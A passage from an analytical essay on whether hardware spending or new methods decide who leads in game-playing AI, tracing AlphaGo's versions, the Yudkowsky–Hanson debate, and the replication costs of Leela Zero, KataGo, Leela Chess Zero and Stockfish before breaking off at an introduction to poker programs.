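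The model also assumes constant budgets. In practice, AI companies' investment in compute rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, which widened the gap between the leaders and everyone else. In narrow domains, the gap may shrink instead. A company that has beaten the world champion at a board game has little reason to spend thirty times more on it, and if it stops investing, the access effect will eventually let others overtake it. The leader can speed this up by releasing its trained network, because followers then don't have to pay for the original training run.

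### Ceilings, thresholds and contests

A lead shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even a very large budget now brings little advantage. If the highest possible rating in the example were 800, the laboratory would already have reached it, and the small group would reach it after two more tenfold gains.

Diminishing returns can have nearly the same effect. Suppose error follows the earlier formula with F = 1 and γ = 0.2. The shared tenfold gain then cuts the laboratory's error rate from 25% to 16% and the small group's from 63% to 40%. The small group still makes two and a half times as many errors, but the difference falls from 38 percentage points to 24. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue on similar grounds in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even companies whose compute grows exponentially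 faster than their rivals' will eventually have little advantage in capabilities.

That conclusion depends on what one measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares the leading language models with an imagined follower on a smaller budget, using two related measures. The first is the chance of completing a task of a given length, which can't exceed 100%, so the gap must close once both models are good enough. The second is the length of task a model can manage, which has no upper limit, so the gap need not close. Accuracy in predicting a protein's structure is the first kind of measure. Elo ratings are closer to the second, at least until programs approach perfect play.

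Sometimes a system only has to reach a fixed level of performance. An app that has to recognise a short list of spoken commands gains nothing from a better grasp of rare words. If 600 points were enough to beat the human champion, the laboratory would reach that score before any efficiency gain, and the small group would reach it after two tenfold gains. From then on, both could beat the champion, and the laboratory's larger budget would give it no advantage in doing so.

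Direct competition has the opposite effect, because even a small advantage can bring most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues mention automated trading, in which a slightly faster program can take the profit before others react. Similarly, many organisations can now field a Go program that beats every human, but a modest lead in rating is enough to win most long matches between programs.

### Where the three views disagree

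| Question | Compute decides | Insight decides | Each decides something different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reaches a new level first? | Whoever spends most on the domain | Whoever has the best method, even on a small budget | Whoever has a new method, if its advantage exceeds the gap in budgets |
| What does an older method gain from much more hardware? | Enough to catch up | Very little | Some strength, but too late to be first |
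| Who is strongest a few years after publication? | The biggest spender | Whoever has added the best further ideas | The biggest spender among those using the published method |
| How fast do followers' costs fall? | About as fast as chips get cheaper | Much faster, with each new idea | Sharply after publication, slowly while the method is secret |
| How long does a lead last? | As long as the lead in spending | Until rivals learn the idea or find a better one | Followers soon reach the leader's old level, but the leader stays ahead if it keeps spending |

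A first success by a company like DeepMind fits all three views, because the company has both a great deal of hardware and many of the best researchers. Cases in which a small group came first or a well-funded organisation failed are more informative. So are experiments that run an old method on modern hardware, or a modern method on old hardware, because they change only one factor.

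## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero: hardware or method

DeepMind's Go program went through four main versions between 2015 and 2017. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the other three. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. The two papers give ratings and chips for each version, so readers can check whether strength rose with hardware.

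### Playing hardware and training hardware

| Version | Chips used in play | Elo | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 50 GPUs for about 29 days |
| AlphaGo Fan, cluster | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Same networks |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Several months |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | 3 days, 4.9 million self-play games |
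| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 40 days, 29 million self-play games |

The ratings come from games at five seconds a move. After the Lee Sedol match, the program became much stronger while the hardware it played on shrank from 48 TPUs to 4, so DeepMind's progress in that period can't have come from playing on more hardware.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan's networks for about four GPU-years in total. The training also required 30 million self-play games, which the program played without search, using one network evaluation per move. AlphaGo Zero played only 4.9 million games in its short training run, but it ran 1,600 simulations before every move, so its self-play required about 260 times as many evaluations.

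DeepMind reports that each such search took about 0.4 seconds. If games averaged 200 moves, a single machine would have needed about 12 years to play them all, and finishing in three days would have required about 1,500. This is a rough estimate, because the program resigned clearly lost games and a machine may have run several searches at once. Still, AlphaGo Zero played its matches on 4 TPUs, a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it.

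Some of that training replaced computation that AlphaGo Fan had to do during play. The network from AlphaGo Zero's long run had a rating of 3,055 when choosing moves without search, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan with search on 176 GPUs.

### What the 2015 cluster added

AlphaGo Fan combined tree search with two neural networks. The policy network, which proposed moves, learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier work. The value network estimated who would win. The program averaged this estimate with the result of a rollout, a quick game that it played to the end using a much simpler way of choosing moves.

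One evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of rollouts that used a full policy network, with a 15,000th of the computation. When DeepMind trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on positions it had seen but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network learns little from them about judging new positions. DeepMind then trained it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, and the error on new positions fell to 0.234.

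Silver and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the hardware. At two seconds a move and with 40 parallel search threads, going from one GPU to two added 557 points, and from two to eight added 152. Moving from eight GPUs on one machine to a cluster with 176 GPUs added another 250 points. The largest cluster they tried, with 280 GPUs, added only 28 more.

The cluster's 250-point advantage may have decided the match with Fan Hui. DeepMind fixed its rating scale by setting him at 2,908, which makes AlphaGo on one machine about his equal, with an expected score of 47% per game. The cluster's expected score was 79%. Over five games, those scores give a 45% chance of winning the match on one machine and a 93% chance on the cluster. The comparison is rough because Fan Hui and the cluster played only ten games, of which the cluster won eight, and those games allowed much more time per move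 than the rating games. But it suggests that the method brought DeepMind level with a professional and that the cluster made a convincing win likely.

DeepMind also removed parts of the program and measured what was left, using one machine and five seconds a move.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
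| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search and rollouts, neither network | 1,457 |

Removing any one component lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 to 813 points, much more than the cluster added. The version with neither network was weaker than Crazy Stone (rated 1,929), the strongest commercial program in the test. AlphaGo's lead over other programs in 2015 therefore depended mainly on its networks and how DeepMind combined them with search.

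Hardware still mattered, because the networks were useful only on fast chips. The policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, while the simple rollout method took 2 microseconds. Even a better network could make the program worse if it was slower. When DeepMind averaged one version of the policy network over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, its win rate against the standard network rose from 67% to 69% without search. With search, its win rate fell from 55% to 5%, because each evaluation took almost eight times as long.

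### Brundage's allowance for hardware and effort

In March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how large AlphaGo's advance would look after allowing for its computing resources. AlphaGo's published lead of 961 points over the earlier program Crazy Stone came from a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and no GPUs, and Brundage could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs. He noted that with one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen, another rival program.

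Even on one GPU, AlphaGo was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, about one amateur rank, although DeepMind gave it two seconds a move and Crazy Stone five. With two GPUs the lead grew to 809 points, probably because a single GPU could not keep up with 40 search threads. Almost any research group could afford two GPUs, so most of AlphaGo's lead did not depend on the hardware it used in play. Training it on 50 GPUs for a month would have been harder for a small group to afford.

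Brundage also took people and data into account. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, far more than any earlier Go program, and some of them, including David Silver and Aja Huang, were already experts in computer Go. The team had collected a large set of human games, and in 2016 nobody could tell how much these games contributed to the program's strength. Brundage suggested keeping separate records of the best result with small resources and the best with very large ones, because comparing Crazy Stone with the AlphaGo cluster mixes the two categories.

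Brundage doubted that the victory was as sudden as people claimed. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected such a win to take another decade. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by about one year. Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing AI, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was impressive and perhaps a few years ahead of the trend set by small teams, but he was not sure it was ahead of a trend adjusted for the extra people, data and hardware.

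That is a reasonable answer to whether progress had jumped, but it doesn't settle why DeepMind made that progress, because the factors Brundage adjusts for are themselves possible reasons for its lead. His essay also mistakenly overstates the networks' strength. He writes that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without tree search, but the policy network alone was about 400 points weaker than Crazy Stone. AlphaGo did beat the other programs without rollouts, but it was still using tree search.

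Brundage made one forecast from hardware alone. Between 8 and 280 GPUs, each doubling had added about 54 Elo points on average. He extended the trend to about five minutes of thinking per move and reached a rating of roughly 3,500, about Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo beat Lee, but the match was a poor test of the forecast because DeepMind had also improved the method. AlphaGo Lee, the version that played the match, had larger networks, and its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. DeepMind repeated this process several times.

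AlphaGo Lee also had better chips. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) charts the rated power of the hardware each version played on, which fell from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee and far less for the two later versions. It credits the drop to hardware at first and "more recently algorithmic advances". That fits the order of events, since DeepMind replaced GPUs with TPUs before the Lee Sedol match and redesigned the network and training method after it.

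### What changed in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Lee used separate policy and value networks with an ordinary convolutional design. AlphaGo Zero used one network with two outputs and a residual design, in which each block of layers only has to learn a correction to its input. Other researchers had already published residual networks for image recognition. To measure the effect of these choices, Silver and colleagues trained four networks, one for each combination, on the same self-play games and gave them the same search. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

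Such gains are hard to express as an amount of hardware. At 54 points per doubling, the average for AlphaGo Fan, a gain of 600 points would take about 2,000 times as many GPUs. But *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which analyses Facebook's rebuilt version of AlphaZero, reports that doubling the search still added about 200 points to the final model. At that rate, eight times as much search would be enough. The rates may differ partly because spreading one search over many machines is less efficient than searching for longer. If so, Brundage's forecast underestimated the value of extra thinking time.

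The experiment with four networks does not test the training loop, because all four learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already played. DeepMind came closer to testing it when it trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human moves. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. Self-play was plainly the better way to train, but it also used much more computation than learning from a fixed set of about 160,000 human games, so the result can't be credited to the method alone.

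Most of AlphaGo's improvement after the Lee Sedol match did not require DeepMind to discard human games. AlphaGo Master shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm and played on the same number of TPUs, but it started from human games and kept rollouts and hand-designed features. Its rating was still 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's and only 327 below that of AlphaGo Zero's long run.

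### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence in his long-running debate with the economist Robin Hanson over "foom", the idea that one AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson doubted that a system's architecture, or basic design, mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. If Hanson was right, a single laboratory should find it hard to get far ahead.

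In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo Zero played better because it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. It did not need a market of suppliers, because it consisted of one network and a search. In about two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. He reasons that if other organisations could not build their own AlphaGo Zero, either they lacked Google's TPUs, or DeepMind had a rare ability to make existing ideas such as residual networks work, or both.

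The published results support much of this. The two changes in network design were simple and added about 1,200 points. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules of Go, a scoring method, and the board's grid shape and symmetries. In DeepMind's tests, its programs were also far stronger than the others. After only three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won every game against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

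Yudkowsky describes AlphaGo Zero as using 4 TPUs and reaching superhuman strength in three days, but this leaves out the machines that generated the training games. The strongest version also had a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days. He attributes the speed of progress to a better and simpler architecture, although DeepMind had also changed its chips and greatly increased the computation used for training. DeepMind had both of the advantages he uses to explain its lead, TPUs and expertise, so its own results cannot show how much each contributed. The amount others later had to spend to copy the program is better evidence.

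Hanson replied that he had never denied that architecture matters in simple tools. Computer science has produced many tools that far exceed human ability at one task, such as methods for sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new one. In his view, most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, so one more is weak evidence about systems that could do most of the work in an economy. He had also argued that one innovation by a small, secretive team can occasionally, though rarely, make a big difference to a single product, and that a Go program is about as narrow as a typical product. To persuade him, Yudkowsky would need data from many software projects showing that AI advances are unusually large and general.

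The two men hardly disagree about narrow domains. Both accept that one team with a good method can get well ahead in Go. In his reply, Hanson convincingly defends his view of broader systems, since evidence from a single board game can do little to refute it. But he concedes that a market full of capable companies did not stop DeepMind from taking a large lead in this one task.

### Facebook's Darkforest

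Facebook was also working on Go and could have afforded as much hardware as DeepMind used. Its researchers Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu built Darkforest, which combined tree search with a neural network that proposed moves. They were not copying AlphaGo, since DeepMind kept its victory over Fan Hui private until January 2016. By then, according to Brundage, Darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan on KGS, a strong amateur rank.

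The largest version of Darkforest used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, though fewer CPUs. It was still far weaker. Crazy Stone was ranked 6 dan on the same server, and DeepMind equates one rank with about 230 points, which would put Darkforest near 1,700, almost 1,200 points below single-machine AlphaGo. Ranks on a public server are a rough guide, and the version that earned this rank may have run on fewer chips. Even so, the number of GPUs used in play cannot explain so large a lead for AlphaGo.

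Unlike AlphaGo, Darkforest had no value network. That explains only part of the gap, because AlphaGo without its value network still had a rating of 2,416. The rest could be due to better networks, search or engineering, all of which are easier to achieve with 15 to 20 people than with the one or two Brundage counts at Facebook.

Darkforest is good evidence that an organisation's wealth does not predict its results when it assigns only a small team to a problem. It is much weaker evidence that Facebook lacked the necessary insight, because the program was improving quickly and Tian and Zhu had already identified ways to make it stronger. Lemire's guess that Facebook would have solved Go within a year or two could still be right.

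### Expert Iteration

Researchers had already published parts of AlphaGo Zero's training loop, in which the search and the network improve each other. Silver and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues, who trained a network to imitate tree search in Atari video games but never used the network to improve the search. Other researchers had used a related loop to play Tetris, with simple rollouts instead of tree search and hand-designed features instead of a deep network.

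Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London found the full loop independently and published it in May 2017, five months before DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero. They called it Expert Iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained a program without human games, using far less computation than DeepMind, and it beat MoHex, a former champion among Hex programs.

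DeepMind probably had the idea working first, since AlphaGo Master was already using the same learning algorithm in January 2017. But DeepMind had not published the algorithm, so the London university group must have reached the idea without seeing it. A university could therefore find the method with modest hardware, which counts against the view that only a company with Google's resources could have thought of it. The discovery still depended partly on DeepMind's earlier work, because the 2016 paper had already shown how well neural networks and tree search worked together.

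Hex is also a much easier game in which to test the idea. Anthony, Tian and Barber used a board of 81 cells, whereas a full Go board has 361 points, and beating another Hex program is easier than beating the best human Go players. Norelli (2023, *Artificial Scientific Discovery*) later applied AlphaGo Zero's method, with some changes to speed up learning, to Othello, another smaller game. Using ordinary hardware and free cloud services, he produced a program strong enough to play a live match against a former world champion. Norelli already knew that the method worked in Go, whereas Anthony, Tian and Barber would have had to pay for a far larger training run to find out, with no assurance that it would succeed.

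## What it cost others to match AlphaZero in Go and chess

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method in October 2017 and extended it to chess two months later, but it released neither its code nor its trained networks. Anyone who wanted an equally strong program had to pay for a new training run. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) estimates that releasing the code and networks would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. The groups that trained their own programs anyway show how long a lead in hardware lasts once the method is public.

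### Volunteers, Facebook and Tencent

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written chess and Go programs, started Leela Zero in late 2017. According to the project's page, recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so Pascutto chose to start small and share the work. In an October 2017 email discussion, *Zero performance*, he estimated that less demanding settings, including a smaller network, would reduce the computation by a factor of 32, and that ten people could then get some results within a few months. He didn't know how much weaker the program would play as a result, but the games could later be reused to train a larger network.

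Volunteers downloaded a program that played games on their graphics cards and uploaded the results to a central server. Some ran it on free trials of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Wu recalls that Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level.

Facebook had the hardware to move much faster. Its researchers began early in 2018 and had a strong prototype by April, according to *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018). Using 50 seconds a move, the prototype won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, who had no time limit. It also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest Go program with public code, by 980 games to 18, a lead of about 700 Elo points.

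Facebook then did a longer, cleaner training run with 2,000 GPUs for self-play and 8 for training. The run lasted 16 days, and the network reached superhuman strength after 9. Wu estimates that the run had used about 74 GPU-years by the point from which Facebook took its final network. That network was about 150 points stronger than the prototype. DeepMind's papers had left out some settings, such as how strongly the search favours untried moves, so the team had to choose its own. *ELF OpenGo* describes training on this scale as out of reach for most researchers.

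Tencent's PhoenixGo was a side project by several engineers who worked on machine translation for the company's WeChat app. They trained it on WeChat's spare server capacity, as TechNode (2018) reports. It began playing on Tencent's Go site in January 2018 and won 200 games in a row in April. Later that month it won a tournament in Fuzhou, defeating Leela Zero and the proprietary program FineArt, according to *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*. BestHub's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources* reports that the project used thousands of idle servers without graphics processors. BestHub is a weak source, and its article leaves out how long the servers ran, so it doesn't establish the total cost.

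Two companies with plenty of hardware therefore had programs at professional level or above about six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, while the volunteers needed more than a year. All three groups could work from the same papers, so this order fits the idea that compute decides who catches up first. It is less certain that anyone had matched DeepMind by then. *ELF OpenGo* calls its network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, but nobody outside DeepMind could play against those.

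The volunteers also benefited from Facebook's spending, because Facebook released its code and networks, and Leela Zero added games played by the ELF prototypes to its own training data. Leela Zero's last networks rated well above ELF's final one in Wu's tests. But they were twice as deep, and the tests gave each program the same number of simulations per move, which favours the larger network.

### How KataGo saved compute

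KataGo lowered the cost much further, with help from Jane Street, which made Wu's test runs possible.

| Program | Builder | Training hardware | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Volunteers | Home graphics cards, free cloud trials | More than a year | Top level, with help from ELF's games |
| PhoenixGo | Tencent engineers | Spare WeChat servers | A few months | Won the Fuzhou tournament, April 2018 |
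| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 2,000 V100 GPUs | About 2 weeks (74 GPU-years) | Prototype beat professionals 20–0 |
| KataGo | David Wu, with Jane Street | About 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days (1.4 GPU-years) | Beat ELF's final network |

Most of KataGo's techniques get more learning out of each simulation or each game. The first, which Wu calls *playout cap randomisation* (a playout is one simulation in the tree search), addresses a conflict in AlphaZero's training loop. Each game has only one result, so the network best learns to judge positions from many games with quick searches. But its move probabilities improve only if the search is deep enough to produce different ones.

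AlphaZero compromised on 800 playouts for every move. KataGo at first used 600 playouts on a random quarter of moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with a full search. Its average was therefore

0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts per move

With the computation needed for one game at 600 playouts per move, KataGo could play about 2.7 games, but together they produced a third fewer well-searched positions than the single game would have. After two days, Wu raised the two playout limits to 1,000 and 200.

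The second technique, *forced playouts*, helps the program discover moves it would normally dismiss. The noise in AlphaZero's search brings up unfamiliar moves, but if such a move looks bad at first, the search may drop it before finding out that it was good. Once KataGo has tried a move, it gives that move at least

√(2 × P × N)

playouts, where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the total number of playouts so far. With P = 0.02 and N = 600, the minimum is about 5. Most of these moves really are bad, and a network trained on the raw counts would learn to suggest them. KataGo therefore subtracts the forced playouts before training, unless the search came to prefer the move. Wu calls this step *policy target pruning*.

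Another change, *global pooling*, computes averages and maximums over the entire board and feeds them back to every point. An ordinary convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points, so what happens in one corner affects the evaluation of another only after many layers. Whole-board information is useful in Go because some local fights, known as ko, depend on threats elsewhere.

KataGo also learns from *auxiliary targets*, extra predictions that it needs only for training. It predicts who will own each point, the final score and the opponent's next move. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had earlier used the idea of predicting the opponent's next move in Facebook's Darkforest, where it improved the prediction of human moves. Tian later led ELF, which instead followed AlphaZero's method closely.

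Finally, Wu gave the network some *game-specific features*. They indicate how many free points adjoin each group, which areas are permanently safe, and whether a player can capture stones in a ladder, a long forced chase across the board. A conventional routine can work out ladders directly, but ELF's network had to learn them from self-play and never fully mastered them.

To measure each contribution, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days with one component removed.

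| Component removed | Elo after about two days | Speed-up from the component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | – |
| Playout cap randomisation | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Game-specific features | 1,168 | 1.55 |

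The six factors multiply to 9.1. The four general techniques contribute a factor of about 3.6, and the two that depend on knowledge of Go contribute about 2.6. Human knowledge was therefore well worth using, contrary to Sutton's advice, at least on a budget of this size. Three of the general techniques (global pooling, forced playouts with pruning, and prediction of the opponent's reply) had little effect early in the runs and more later, so their share might have been larger in longer tests.

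### The rest of the fiftyfold saving

That leaves a factor of about 5.5, which Wu puts down partly to the short ablation runs and partly to infrastructure and implementation.

Faster code probably explains little of the difference. Wu's factor of 50 is based on network evaluations, so it doesn't depend on how quickly each team's chips produced them. Using chip-time instead gives 74 ÷ 1.4, or about 53. Since the two ratios are close and both teams used the same model of GPU, they seem to have got similar amounts of work out of each one.

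By a rough calculation, the published settings account for most of the saving without any difference in the speed of the code. KataGo played 4.2 million games and ELF about 20 million, a factor of 4.8. For most of its run, KataGo averaged 400 playouts a move, a quarter of ELF's 1,600. KataGo also started with a small network and reached ELF's size only after seven and a half days. If its chips did the same amount of work every day, the smaller networks reduced the average computation per evaluation by a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying 4.8, 4 and 2.7 gives about 52. ELF took its final network before the end of its run and reused some stored evaluations, and allowing for both lowers the product to about 35.

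The ablations measured only some of this. Wu compared playout cap randomisation with fixed limits of 100 to 600 playouts, so he never tested ELF's 1,600, and he didn't train a version that used the full-sized network from the start. Much of the unexplained factor therefore probably comes from well-chosen settings. These are more engineering than insight, since Leela Zero had already started with small networks and enlarged them.

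Finding good settings still takes experiments. The paper reports ten ablation runs of about two days each. If each used as many GPUs as the main run, together they took about 1.5 GPU-years, slightly more than the main run.

Wu compared KataGo with ELF, and the fiftyfold saving in compute may be smaller against AlphaZero. AlphaZero used 800 playouts a move, half as many as ELF, so some of the saving may come from ELF's settings. Still, ELF and KataGo used the same chip, so none of the saving came from cheaper hardware. A gap this large strongly suggests that followers' costs can fall faster than chip prices.

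### KataGo after 2019, and how to beat it

KataGo's next large run lasted about five months, ending in June 2020. According to KataGo's project page, the run surpassed the earlier 19-day run within 12 to 14 days and later became much stronger than Leela Zero's best networks. Since November 2020, volunteers have supplied the games KataGo trains on. By April 2026, its training site had received 93 million games from 1,385 people, although the five largest contributors had generated 37% of them.

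The strongest network with a reliable rating on the site was released in March 2026. A contributor called hzy trained it mostly on KataGo's public games, using a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's settings), with support from the company ZhiziGo. Public games let an outsider with a better training method skip self-play and avoid most of the cost.

A top-rated Go program can still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. Their programs win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. It also works against other superhuman programs, and KataGo remained vulnerable after extra training against the attack.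 The ratings on KataGo's site come from games between its own networks, so a weakness that all of those networks share could easily go undetected.

### Leela Chess Zero

A chess version was easier to build and evaluate. AlphaZero had needed only nine hours of training for chess, and Tanksley and Wunsch note that strong conventional programs already existed for comparison. Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, adapted Leela Zero's code to create Leela Chess Zero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*.

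Volunteers again supplied the games. In October 2018 the project's blog, Leela Chess Zero (2018), estimated that one of DeepMind's 5,000 TPUs was equivalent to about ten high-end gaming cards, which meant that a home computer would need many years to match a few hours of DeepMind's training. This probably exaggerates the gap, since DeepMind likened the same chip to a single Titan V graphics card. Leela took several months to reach grandmaster level. It first beat a human grandmaster in April 2018, four months after DeepMind's chess paper, and in February 2019 it won a cup at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading contest for chess programs.

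Leela then won TCEC's main title in Season 17 but lost the Season 18 final to Stockfish 53.5–46.5, as *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* records. It beat Stockfish 106–94 in Chess.com's 2020 championship, as Doggers reports in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. That score implies a lead of about 21 Elo points, so the two programs were nearly equal.

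Leela has probably overtaken AlphaZero too. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) says that people believe Leela's later networks are stronger than those DeepMind described, though no match can settle this while AlphaZero remains private. The project later replaced its convolutional networks with transformers. *Chessformer* (2026) trained new networks on games from one of Leela's 2024 training runs, without any self-play. In early tests, the new networks were almost equally strong whether they learned from games played by convolutional networks or by transformers. The strength of the network that played the games seems to matter much more than its design, so a public archive of strong games is especially valuable to anyone trying to catch up.

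### Stockfish and a small network from shogi

Stockfish's developers kept their conventional search rather than copying AlphaZero, and replaced the part that judges each position. The old evaluation used formulas that experts had written by hand, based on concepts such as king safety. The new one uses a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Shogi programmers used NNUE first, and others then brought it to Stockfish.

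NNUE is fast because a chess move usually changes only a few of the network's inputs. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the knight's contribution on the old square and adds its contribution on the new one, instead of recomputing the whole first layer. Ordinary processors can do this quickly enough for Stockfish to keep searching huge numbers of positions.

The network learned from millions of positions that a program had evaluated with a search of moderate depth. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 Elo points in fast test games. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in 2018 was about 52 points, though in slower games and against an older version. The Stockfish project said that version 12, which used the new network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. By 2022, programs of this type beat Leela Chess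 Zero and ran on a standard home computer, according to Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess*.

Stockfish still leads in 2026. In September 2025 it beat Leela in the final of TCEC Season 28 with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). In the next final, which finished in April 2026, it beat a newcomer called Reckless to win its 19th TCEC title and its 12th in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Reckless had kept Leela out of the final but was probably no harder for Stockfish to beat. On the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), Uri Blass notes that Reckless scored 41 points out of 100, while Leela had scored between 41.5 and 48 in each of the previous six finals.

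Stockfish's recovery is stronger evidence for the importance of insight than KataGo's success. KataGo improved a method DeepMind had invented, whereas the decisive idea in chess, NNUE, came from a separate community of shogi programmers. NNUE made better use of hardware that almost everyone owned. It also came more than twenty years after chess programs became superhuman, when one might have expected few large improvements to be left. DeepMind did not try to keep its lead in chess, so the case can't show whether a much larger budget would have beaten NNUE.

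### Training a chess program on one machine

In 2022 Klein thought chess too complex to train effectively from self-play on a standard PC, so his book used hexapawn, a much smaller game. In September 2026 Braun's *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reported training a chess program from random play in two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. That is 480 GPU-hours, compared with 45,000 chip-hours for AlphaZero, which trained for nine hours on 5,000 TPUs. The comparison is rough because the chips differ and the programs are not equally strong.

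Braun's network has 6.3 million parameters and played 3.25 million games. It reached a rating of 3,251, give or take about 45 points, with 100,000 simulations per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less. Without search, its rating was only 1,658.

The higher rating comes from games against Stockfish 13 with a strict limit on how many positions it could examine, so it is not evidence of superhuman strength. In the hardest match, Braun's program scored 53% against Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions per move. In its 2018 match with AlphaZero, Stockfish examined that many positions in about a three-hundredth of a second. The result shows that one machine can now train a very strong chess program, but it does not show that such a program can rival the best ones.

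Some of KataGo's methods carried over to chess. Braun also started with a small network, enlarged it during training and gave it global pooling. Playout cap randomisation, which uses quick searches to produce more games, did not help. Chess games are shorter than Go games, and the network was already learning to judge positions well, so it gained less from extra games. In Braun's version the quick searches took up 43% of the search work, but the program did not train directly on the positions searched this way. A method that saves compute in one game can therefore waste it in another, and a follower may need to run experiments to find out which published ideas apply.

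Several other promising ideas failed too. For example, letting the program decide how much to search each position brought its choices closer to those of a deep search, but the networks trained this way were 60 to 100 points weaker. Many of the changes that worked were engineering improvements. Better software for running the network made it 1.86 times as fast, and lower-precision arithmetic sped up a network designed for it by a further factor of 1.31. Reducing the CPU work needed to keep the GPUs busy raised search speed by another 20%, and more than doubled it when few CPU cores were available.

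## Poker, Stratego and video games: when small groups were first

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero started from a method that DeepMind had already published. Poker is a better test of whether a modestly funded group can reach a result first, because two university groups beat professionals at its most studied form before any company did.

Poker is a game of imperfect information, since players cannot see each other's cards. The best move in Go depends only on the position, but the value of a poker bet also depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. Opponents will fold to someone who bets only with strong hands, and someone who bets with every hand will lose money to anyone who calls. Poker programs therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other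 loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often will at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does.

### Three poker programs

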